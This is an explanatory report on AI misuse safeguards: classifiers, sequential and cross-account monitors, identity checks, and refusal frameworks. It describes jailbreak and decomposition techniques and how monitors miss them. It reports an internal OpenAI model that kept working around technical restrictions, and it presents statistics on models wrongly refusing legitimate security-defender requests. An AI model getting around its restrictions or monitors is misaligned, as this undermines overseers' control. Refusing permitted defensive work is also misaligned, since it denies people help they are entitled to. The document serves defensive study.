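### Reading both sides of an exchange

Even if the model complies with a request it should refuse, a classifier can still block the answer. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that testers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model disguise its answer. For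 example, if the user and the model have agreed to call a chemical "food flavouring", the answer looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the output.

Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. It used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the model has already computed. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both.

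Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious vulnerability is any method that got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
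| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system has the best record, but the counts are very small. At the earlier pair's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides helps, though the bounties, some of the questions and the protected models also changed between tests.

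Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds roughly 1% to computing, down from 23.7% for the first published version. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused one query in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals should be no higher than that.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single method that worked on all eight questions. Testers also found none for the version with two classifiers in stages, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The result for the final system is therefore encouraging but provisional.

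These classifiers also cover a narrow field. They would not stop the contract assistant from emailing a competitor, because contracts have nothing to do with weapons. A probe trained on conversations may need new training examples with tools to work in agents, since Pan and colleagues found that tool schemas weakened a harm signal computed from chat. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that later fine-tuning is less of a threat to a probe that reads the request than to one that reads only the position just before the answer.

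### Judging the session again at each step

Exchange classifiers look for harmful content, but a harmful task can be divided so that no single step contains any. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (ICLR 2026) proposes using a separate model to evaluate all the steps so far each time a new one arrives.

Suppose someone asks the contract assistant, in four separate requests, to find the confidential contracts, put them in one file, look up a competitor's address, and email the file there. A monitor that checks only the third request finds a search for an address. The sequential monitor checks the first three requests together, and the combination is grounds for stopping the run before the fourth.

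The researchers built a collection of 4,634 harmful tasks in question answering, image generation and work by agents, each with a version divided into harmless-looking steps. GPT-4o carried out 87% of the divided tasks on average. A small model with carefully written instructions stopped 93% of them, more than either the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%, and mixing in many unrelated requests did not defeat it.

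That result is far more encouraging than the one Brown and colleagues got from their stateful monitor, most of whose alarms were false. One likely reason is that the sequential monitor follows the steps of one task in order, which reveals much more of the task's purpose.

An operator also cannot tell from a defence rate of 93% what share of alarms will be correct. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless sessions. In 100,000 sessions, it would stop 93 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to wrongly stop fewer than one harmless session in 1,000.

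Timing also limits the benefit. Stopping the contract assistant just before the email prevents the disclosure entirely, but if the task is to collect information, a monitor that detects the purpose at the fifth of six questions acts after four have been answered. The monitor can also combine only the steps it receives, so when a person opens a new session, it doesn't count the steps from the previous one.

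### Watching a long run

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI described a similar problem in a model that nobody was trying to misuse. The company said it had given some staff access to an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached a technical restriction. The new one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it, and OpenAI paused access.

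Its existing controls had judged actions one at a time, blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. The incidents showed that a series of acceptable steps could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. For example, an AI assistant in an office might be allowed to read contracts, copy files and tidy shared folders. Using only those permissions, it could expose a contract to someone outside the company by copying it into a folder that a supplier can open.

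OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also turned the incidents into new tests. After finding that models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, it trained the model to retain them. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator thezvi links the trouble to training the model to keep working without giving up, which would mean that its useful persistence also made it harder to stop.

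To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, but gave no rate, and it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The same incidents had shaped the safeguards, so the replay was an easier test than new situations would be. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model could stop on its machine. The command timed out and did no damage, but a stricter judge might have rated it by what it would have done.

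OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version cautious and was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This design works when the user wants to stop the behavior that the monitor flags, as an employee would if their assistant did something unintended. An attacker who receives the alert will tell the model to continue, so to guard against misuse, the alert has to reach someone other than the user.

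#### The cost and speed of monitoring

OpenAI later sent its internal alerts to staff. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, attributes the tighter safeguards to a security incident during testing and early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the expanded monitoring system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. Anthropic's classifiers add about 1%, but they check for only one family of dangerous content, while OpenAI's system reads agents' reasoning and investigates what looks suspicious.

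OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system as it stood in October. Probes on the model's activations come first, followed by a model that reviews the run, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the checks that use few resources cover everything, and those that use more cover only what the lighter checks flag.

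The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the software that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from noticing a problem and deciding to stop the run. Half an hour may be quick enough for a project that takes days, but it may be too slow to prevent an email or a payment, which takes seconds.

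Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour. The Next Web cites OpenAI's earlier finding that this technique does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent.

Long transcripts are also hard to judge. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent runs of between 2 and 64 turns. Two that were almost perfect on short runs did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-run scores did not predict the drop. A monitor therefore needs testing on runs as long as those it will watch. More context did not help when a single transcript held no information to separate the good case from the bad, and the monitors then scored about 50% at every length.

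### Combining the layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes combining trained behaviour with sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together let through only 0.1% if their misses are independent, but the full 10% if they all miss the same requests.

Some published results show how much safeguards' misses overlap. With PING, the Llama programming agent refused 35.6% of harmful tasks, and a separate classifier called WildGuard flagged 12.2%. Together they would have stopped 43.5% if they were independent, but they stopped 39.1%, so the agent had already refused most of the tasks that WildGuard flagged. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair stopped 80.8%, slightly more than the 77.7% expected if they were independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe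 and their classifier made less similar mistakes than two classifiers did, and worked better in combination. Combining safeguards that use different kinds of evidence seems to work better than combining several versions of the same one.

Mistaken refusals also add up across safeguards. If three safeguards each independently flag 2% of legitimate requests, and a flag from any one of them leads to a refusal, almost 6% of legitimate requests are refused. Sending doubtful cases to a more careful check, as Anthropic does, keeps that rate down.

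The next round of fine-tuning may undo refusal training, each classifier covers only the harms its rules describe, and monitors can act late or interrupt honest work. These weaknesses suggest using different safeguards for different kinds of harm. For an irreversible action, such as emailing a contract, the safeguard has to act before the tool runs. A fixed permission or a manager's approval does this whatever the model decides. The blocking in the GAP study reduced leaks in this way, even though it did not change what the models attempted. A slower monitor is better suited to harm that builds up over many steps, where there is still time to intervene.

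Multiplying the rates in these studies would not show how strong a combined system is, because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions of refusal. A useful test would run the same harmful and legitimate sessions through the complete system, rerun them with one safeguard removed at a time, and count how much harm gets through and how much legitimate work is blocked.

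## Can a provider detect a harmful task spread over many sessions or accounts?

If someone requests the pieces of a harmful task in separate sessions or from separate accounts, even a perfect method for judging single sessions would not flag any of them. The provider can find the harmful purpose only by examining the records together.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) used 336 cases, half of them harmful, to test how much a provider misses by judging sessions separately. When a detector checked each session by itself, 96.2% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the harmful cases.

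Their own detector, Magnet, keeps an inventory for each user. Experts first list the components a harmful project needs. After each session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and records which of them the outputs supplied. The software adds these components to the user's inventory and raises an alarm when the inventory holds a set share of the list. Harmless sessions and repeated requests add nothing to the inventory.

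Magnet caught 75.0% of the harmful cases. A simpler detector, which gave a judge each user's 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Magnet can find only projects that experts have listed in advance, and the test covered just two. Magnet also assumes that each person keeps the same user ID.

### Rare misuse and false alarms

In a real service, far fewer than half of the cases are harmful, and this changes what an alarm means. The share of harmful cases in the traffic is called the base rate. If the base rate is π, the monitor catches a share *r* of harmful cases, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

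share of alarms that are correct = π*r* / [π*r* + (1 − π)*f*]

Suppose a service has a million harmless sessions and 100 harmful ones. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would raise 5,000 false alarms. If it also caught 90 of the harmful sessions, only 1.8% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct. Reviewers who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 850 hours to find those 90 sessions. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009% for half of the alarms to be correct.

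Magnet's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 6 of the 168 harmless cases, or 3.6%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless users would get about 36,000 false alarms.

Combining evidence from many requests can overcome a low base rate, even when each request is weak evidence. Suppose the odds that an account is harmful are 1 to 10,000, and that a harmful user is three times as likely as an honest one to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the odds only to 3 to 10,000. Ten of them, if they are independent, multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which makes the account about six times as likely to be harmful as harmless.

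The calculation works only if the ten requests belong together. If the attacker spreads them over ten accounts that the provider cannot connect, the odds for each account stay at 3 to 10,000. If the provider wrongly merges ten strangers who made one request each, the same arithmetic makes an innocent group look guilty.

### Letting weak signals accumulate

Davis Brown, who also led the covert-misuse benchmark, worked with another team on a monitor that groups requests by their content, whichever account they come from. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, take as their model case the espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, because Anthropic identified it by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Their monitor aims to make such connections while the misuse is still under way:

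1. An ordinary monitor reads each new request with its context and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Software converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the nearest clusters of earlier requests. If none is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries and discards duplicates. Several moderate scores can together cross a threshold that none of them would reach alone.
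4. When a cluster crosses the threshold, or a single request is suspicious but not enough for an outright refusal, a further judge reads the request together with the most suspicious related entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

Comparing each request with every earlier one would be too slow for live traffic, so the software compares it with one summary point per cluster. The judge in the last step needs much more computing, but the system rarely calls it. The monitor therefore adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic and a noticeable delay to the rest.

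#### The test in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues built a multi-agent system to work on hard exercises from computer-security competitions, which they treated as forbidden for the test. Each sub-agent received only a narrow task. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every exercise divided within one context but only about 20% of those spread over separate contexts.

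They then mixed the harmful conversations into ordinary records of programming and web-browsing agents. The table compares the ordinary monitor with the stateful one. A campaign, meaning all the work on one harmful task, counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
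| 10 | Ordinary | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Stateful | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 9.01% | 85.0% |
| 100 | Stateful | 4.30% | 85.0% |

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. In one comparison at 100 to 1, the number of harmful steps before detection fell about 30%, from 37.2 to 25.4. Brown and colleagues count a missed campaign at its full length, so part of this drop comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than detecting them sooner.

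Brown and colleagues say that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and that it works much better at a ratio of 10 to 1 than at 100 to 1. The table shows that the monitor catches fewer campaigns at the higher ratio. The narrowing advantage is less clear from the table, because the rates of mistaken refusals differ between the two traffic levels. The monitor probably catches fewer campaigns because more harmless requests end up near the harmful ones and dilute the clusters.

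With 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a monitor that refuses 1.47% of the harmless ones makes about 400 mistaken refusals, which is more than the number of harmful conversations. On a real service, probably far fewer than 1 in 100 conversations are harmful, so mistaken refusals would outnumber them by even more. A provider could use such a monitor to choose cases for closer review, but would struggle to justify automatic refusals on this evidence.

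Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. Their work led to changes in how the system groups requests and how long it keeps ambiguous ones. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people trying to get past a refusal tend to reuse variants of the same approach across accounts. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the tasks can still avoid detection.

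### How well monitors judge a single run

Any system that adds up suspicion scores depends on the quality of those scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 agent transcripts, judging each transcript separately. Some transcripts contain a harmful task that a user has divided into steps. Others contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an outsider has planted in a tool result such as an email.

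The benchmark measures whether a monitor raises an alarm and when it first does so. An alarm is on time if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the action that carries out the overall goal. The table gives results for four configurations, all with Gemma 4 26B as the judge.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC, divided tasks | AUROC, prompt injection | Divided tasks flagged at all | Divided tasks flagged on time |
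|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest action, without the history | 0.904 | 0.921 | 78% | 33% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 | 96% | 17% |
| The latest action, with the history | 0.952 | 0.985 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another call picks from the history | 0.953 | 0.990 | 93% | 50% |

Judging the whole conversation worked best for telling harmful tasks that had been divided up from harmless ones, but it was little better than guessing for prompt injection. A planted instruction sounds harmful whether or not the agent obeys it, so a monitor has to look at what the agent does. Judging the agent's action instead of the conversation's intent barely reduced performance on divided tasks and largely solved the problem with prompt injection.

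Every configuration timed its alarms poorly on divided tasks, almost always by raising them too early. An early alarm still prevents the harm, so the low scores do not mean that half of the tasks would have succeeded. But a monitor that flags preparatory steps will also interrupt honest people who take the same steps. Counting alarms up to four messages before the first harmful commitment as on time raised the on-time share by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five configurations for which the researchers report this change.

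Monitors that judged actions also raised alarms when the agent refused. With most models, they did so in 28% to 48% of matched runs where the agent declined at the first harmful point. Pramod and colleagues count these alarms as mistakes, which is reasonable for a single run where nothing harmful happened. But a provider looking across sessions might want to keep that information, because a refused request can reveal what someone is trying to do.

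These results used thresholds that allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless runs. Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the share of divided tasks caught on time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. One model wrote all the agents' messages and imitated all the tools, so the benchmark is better for comparing monitors than for predicting how many real cases they would catch.

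### When two situations look identical

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that better scores cannot help if the requests contain no sign of who will combine the answers.

Suppose a harmful task requires the answers to three requests, and three accounts each send one. One person might control all three accounts and combine the answers on their own computer, or the accounts might belong to three strangers who each use only their own answer. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, a provider that relies only on that information has to make the same decisions in both. If it allows all three requests, the harmful task succeeds in the first case. If it blocks one, it stops the task in the first case but turns away an honest person in the second.

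The argument also applies to anything the provider calculates from the requests, including suspicion scores, embeddings, the model's activations and draft answers. A more capable judge would interpret each request better but would still have no information about where the answers go.

The proof allows the provider unlimited computing and a perfect record of what it can observe. Its main assumptions are about the attacker and the honest users:

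- The attacker can use accounts that the provider cannot connect, and can combine the answers outside the service.
- Honest users ask for the same pieces, and nothing the provider can observe distinguishes their requests from the attacker's.
- The provider decides whether to answer from the requests, the account information and its own earlier decisions, with no independent evidence about who shares answers.

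Under these assumptions, there is an exact exchange rate between security and mistaken refusals. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate that an ideal provider can guarantee for its worst-protected task is

1 − *B*/*D*

or zero if *B* is larger than *D*. *B* is the average number of honest requests that the provider is willing to block. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful task, if it chose the piece with the fewest honest requests in each one.

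Suppose there is one harmful task, and 10 honest users need A, 20 need B and 50 need C. The provider can stop the task by blocking every request for A, which turns away 10 honest users, so *D* = 10. If it will turn away only one honest user on average, it can block A only a tenth of the time, and the attacker succeeds 90% of the time.

A provider can stop attacks while refusing fewer honest requests if honest users return with accounts it recognises and attackers arrive with new ones, since it can then be stricter with newcomers. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, an ideal provider could stop all attacks limited to a single attempt while refusing about 0.80% of the honest requests for the same pieces. If honest users also arrived with new accounts, the figure was 17.54%. When attackers can make repeated attempts, no defence under these assumptions can keep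 both successful attacks and mistaken refusals low, even in the most favourable arrangement.

#### Testing the limit

Sun and colleagues also built a benchmark of 91 programming tasks. Two commercial models refused each task when they received it whole, and a local model with its refusals removed could not complete it directly. Together, the tasks needed 365 pieces of working code. The researchers matched these pieces with 11,393 harmless requests for the same function in an innocent setting, and added many ordinary requests on unrelated subjects.

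A policy could refuse at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. None of the ten policies stopped the attacks within both limits. The ten included a baseline with no defence and a policy that received privileged information about exactly which piece each request would supply. The table shows results for four of the policies when the attacker had one attempt at each piece.

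| Policy | Similar tasks: attacks that succeeded | Similar tasks: matched requests refused | New kinds of task: attacks that succeeded | New kinds of task: matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with a judge, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary with a judge | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
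| Exact knowledge of every piece | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The low success rate in the second row overstates how well the policy works, because the policy achieved it by refusing almost two-thirds of the matched harmless requests. The last row is the most informative, because that policy correctly judged what every request would supply and still stopped the attacks only by refusing more than a fifth of the honest people who wanted the same code.

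Several monitors, including the running summary, at first seemed able to pick out the attackers' requests almost perfectly because the matched harmless requests all began with the same text, left over from how the researchers had generated them. Without that text, the running summary's AUROC for separating the two fell from 0.991 to 0.533, close to guessing. Most of the monitors could still tell requests for the needed pieces from unrelated traffic.

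Sun and colleagues used a small model with 2 billion weights as the judge in their adapted version of the cluster monitor, and gave it shortened requests. The adapted version's complete failure is therefore weak evidence about the original monitor. The benchmark also made the attackers' requests indistinguishable from the matched ones by design, so it shows what happens when that assumption holds, but not how often it holds in real traffic.

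The two studies reach different results mainly because they use different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues simulated a background of general agent work, and parts of the same harmful task resembled one another more than they resembled that background. Sun and colleagues filled the background with harmless requests for the same pieces. Traffic on real services presumably falls between the two, and probably varies by subject. A cluster of requests about one company's servers may stand out, but requests for common programming functions will not. Sun and colleagues note that public data cannot settle the question because it does not show which accounts belong together or who shares answers.

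### Keeping records across sessions

A provider that deletes every request after answering it cannot compare that request with a later one. Anthropic temporarily keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models so that its classifiers can look for patterns across many requests. The company says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default.

Many business customers had agreements under which the provider kept none of their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic as expecting its 30-day data retention requirement to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success". Storing prompts may also conflict with a hospital's or bank's legal duties to its patients or clients.

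In August 2026 OpenAI announced a different arrangement called Private Safety Processing, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity, but no content. Customers can look into alerts themselves and choose whether to share more.

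This protects privacy better, but it gives OpenAI's investigators less information when an alert is ambiguous. The announcement also lists coordination between accounts as a risk, but it doesn't explain how the system would connect pieces held by two customers.

Anthropic soon took a similar approach. The Stack reported that Anthropic had worked with more than 100 customers on a system that leaves the data on infrastructure the customers control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers who keep the data in their own cloud account pay to store and move it.

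### Knowing who is asking

Records help only if the provider can tell which ones belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, devices and internet addresses as links that are harder to change than a user ID, but leave testing them to future work. Each can wrongly link unrelated people. Everyone in a university or office may share an internet address, and a company card may pay for hundreds of employees' accounts.

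Identity checks provide a stronger link. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company asks for them in a few situations, such as when someone wants access to certain capabilities. Users need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A separate company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs, which excludes some people who have done nothing suspicious. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* reports that the data can include the ID's number and the user's date of birth.

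OpenAI asks for more in Daybreak, its programme for people who do security work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes checks of government documents for individuals. OpenAI's support page also lists a paid plan and a physical security key as requirements. Approved users get fewer refusals on security questions, though other safeguards stay in place. Users who do not qualify keep ordinary access.

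The same support page describes some drawbacks. Daybreak is not available in every region, and someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. OpenAI also says it removed access from some approved users after a technical error in its verification process. Those users had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

Programmes like Daybreak control access to requests that look dangerous. The pieces of a divided task look harmless, so an attacker can often get them with an ordinary account and no identity check. To make new accounts harder for attackers to get, a provider would have to verify everyone who can ask for the pieces, which would reduce privacy and convenience for millions of honest users. Even then, several verified people could share their answers, or one person could use other people's accounts.

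### Authorising the work and controlling its results

A provider can also ask for evidence that the user is allowed to do the job. A security tester could register permission to examine one company's servers, and the provider could limit the agent's network access to those servers. The model would then no longer have to judge whether a claim of permission is true. Attackers repeatedly exploited the need for this judgment in the cases Cisco Talos studied. Daybreak requires users to own the systems they work on or have explicit permission to test them.

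How much this helps depends on whether anyone checks the permission and whether software enforces its limits. A box that a user ticks adds little more assurance than a sentence in a prompt would. Real checks take time and favour large organisations with contracts and legal departments. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software may need defensive tools just as much but find it harder to prove their standing. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that these tools should reach defenders broadly while access grows with "trust, validation, and safeguards". The strictest version excludes most people. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

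Controls on outputs can work without identifying which sessions or accounts are connected. Suppose several employees, or one employee with several accounts, use the contract assistant to collect parts of a confidential agreement. The company may never find out that the requests are related. But if documents can leave its network only through a gateway that checks the finished file, the company can stop the disclosure there, however many sessions the work took.

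Restrictions on how results are used work only while the results stay inside a system that someone controls. A provider that runs an agent in its own sandbox can limit what the agent's code connects to, but not after a user copies the code to another computer. It also can't control what a user does with an explanation after reading it in a chat window. Tighter control also makes the product less useful, since programmers usually want to run the code they asked for on their own machines.

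## What should an assistant refuse inside a workflow, and who is responsible?

Most of the work that passes through scaffolds is legitimate, and a model that handles one step often lacks the context to determine what the step is for. Suppose an orchestrator in an accounts department prompts a sub-agent to list every supplier's bank details. Both an auditor and someone planning to redirect payments would need that list. Refusing would usually block an auditor, though always complying would occasionally help a thief.

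A mistaken refusal can also do more damage in a workflow than in chat. A person in a chat can rephrase the question, but a chain of calls may stop, or carry on with a gap that nobody notices. If a workflow makes 20 calls, and each has an independent 1% chance of a mistaken refusal, about 18% of runs will include at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰).

### Judging the step, the whole or the user

One answer is to judge each step by its content and ignore what the user says about its purpose. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue for this because users can lie about their purpose. They found that three leading models refused a request and then complied when only its introduction changed. In their framework, experts rate how much of an attack the response would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how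 much expertise it takes, how much the response would help defenders, and how often honest users make the request. Each organisation then sets its own rule for combining the ratings.

Standard catalogues of attack techniques put questions about making a program start automatically in the same category, whether they concern a Windows computer or a Cisco network device. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows question as less risky, simpler and more common among honest users, so a policy could allow it and refuse the Cisco question.

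The main objection to the framework is that someone can divide a harmful task into steps that each get a harmless rating. Linder and colleagues concede this and say their framework needs controls that evaluate requests together. The ratings are also partly subjective, since experts judge how common a request is based on their own careers.

A second answer is that the assistant should judge the task that the step probably belongs to, because the harm comes from the whole task. An agent can often learn about that task from earlier steps, files or the system it is working on. But this context may be missing or false, and a model that wrongly guesses a task is harmful will refuse honest people. With MOSAIC's safety check, for example, the GPT models refused 19% to 24% of harmless tasks.

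The third approach relies on verified users and controls outside the model. A prompt cannot establish whether someone has permission to test a server, but an identity check or a signed contract can. OpenAI's Daybreak programme now has two levels of access for approved defenders, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) recommends the lower one, Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work. The objection is that verification shuts out people who lack the required documents, and a verified person can still misuse the access.

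The content of a request is enough to justify a refusal if almost nobody has a good reason to make it, as with detailed help in making a biological weapon. When thousands of professionals need the same thing, as in much of cybersecurity, its content is a much weaker reason to refuse, and evidence of permission matters more.

### When models turn defenders away

People who defend computer systems have to study attacks and use attackers' vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models refuse to help them. The researchers, at the data and testing company Scale AI, took 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models failed to help with 291 (12.2%). The failure rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

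The models refused some of the most important work most often. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% about analysing malicious software, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, which defenders' requests often do. The models were probably not just reacting to particular words. A classifier using only attack vocabulary and statements of permission predicted refusals poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57, while one using embeddings of the whole request reached 0.83.

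Stating that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. The two groups may have contained different tasks, so a comparison on the same tasks is more informative. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to remove the mention of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could be chance, because a model may answer the same request on a second attempt. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a mention of authorisation, but the published percentages imply there were only about ten of these.

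*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* reports a much smaller test that suggests the same. The experimenter asked four models to turn 100 harmful queries into safe ones, and ran the test three times. Adding that the work was for AI safety research increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave poorer or partial answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. This is weak evidence because the test covered only one kind of task and one added phrase.

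Attackers in the Cisco Talos logs, by contrast, often got help by claiming to have permission. The same sort of claim can evidently make one model more likely to refuse and another more likely to help, so it is a poor way to convey real permission. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, recommends that the surrounding system supply authorisation as a separate signal instead of as text in a prompt.

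The Scale figures cover only three models, all from 2024. Campbell's summary describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the paper also counts polite deflections and vague advice, which software identified by matching phrases. The study tested single questions, not agents, so its warning that refusals could cripple autonomous defenders is a prediction. The concern that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers is still reasonable, because an attacker can switch to a model without safeguards, while a defender's employer may not allow that.

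### A refusal framework for security agents

An agent can do something a chatbot cannot, which is to inspect the system it has been asked to attack. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, propose that it should do so before deciding whether to help. They sort targets into three groups:

- **Red:** government, healthcare, power grids and transport, where the agent should always refuse.
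- **Green:** obvious practice systems, where it should always help.
- **Yellow:** everything else, where the decision depends on context.

Most security work falls in the yellow group, so the framework leaves the hardest decisions open. The red rule would also prevent a hospital's own security team from getting help with testing the hospital's systems. Jones and colleagues offer the groups as a starting point for discussion.

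The researchers tested eight models in OpenAI's Codex scaffold on 20 web-security challenges, with five runs of each. In one version, the target was a bare practice site under a real organisation's address, so refusing was a mistake. In another, they added pages with the same weaknesses to real websites from the red group, and the agent was supposed to notice that the site was real and refuse. The last column shows how often each model recognised the real site as real when the researchers asked it separately.

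| Model | Refused practice sites | Refused real sites | Recognised real sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 25% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 73% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 35% |

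Most of the models got this backwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refused every practice site and none of the real ones. Both versions showed a real organisation's address, so the address cannot explain the difference. The wording of the task probably can explain it, since models that went ahead on real sites often cited the permission and limits it described. Jones and colleagues conclude that refusals depended almost entirely on the user's request rather than on the system the agent found.

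An agent inspected the target and then refused in only 18 of the 800 runs on real sites. GPT-5.2 refused most often, but it had inspected the target first in only 13 of its 62 refusals. Better recognition alone would not solve the problem, because GPT-5.1 Codex nearly always recognised the real sites and still refused only about a fifth of the time.

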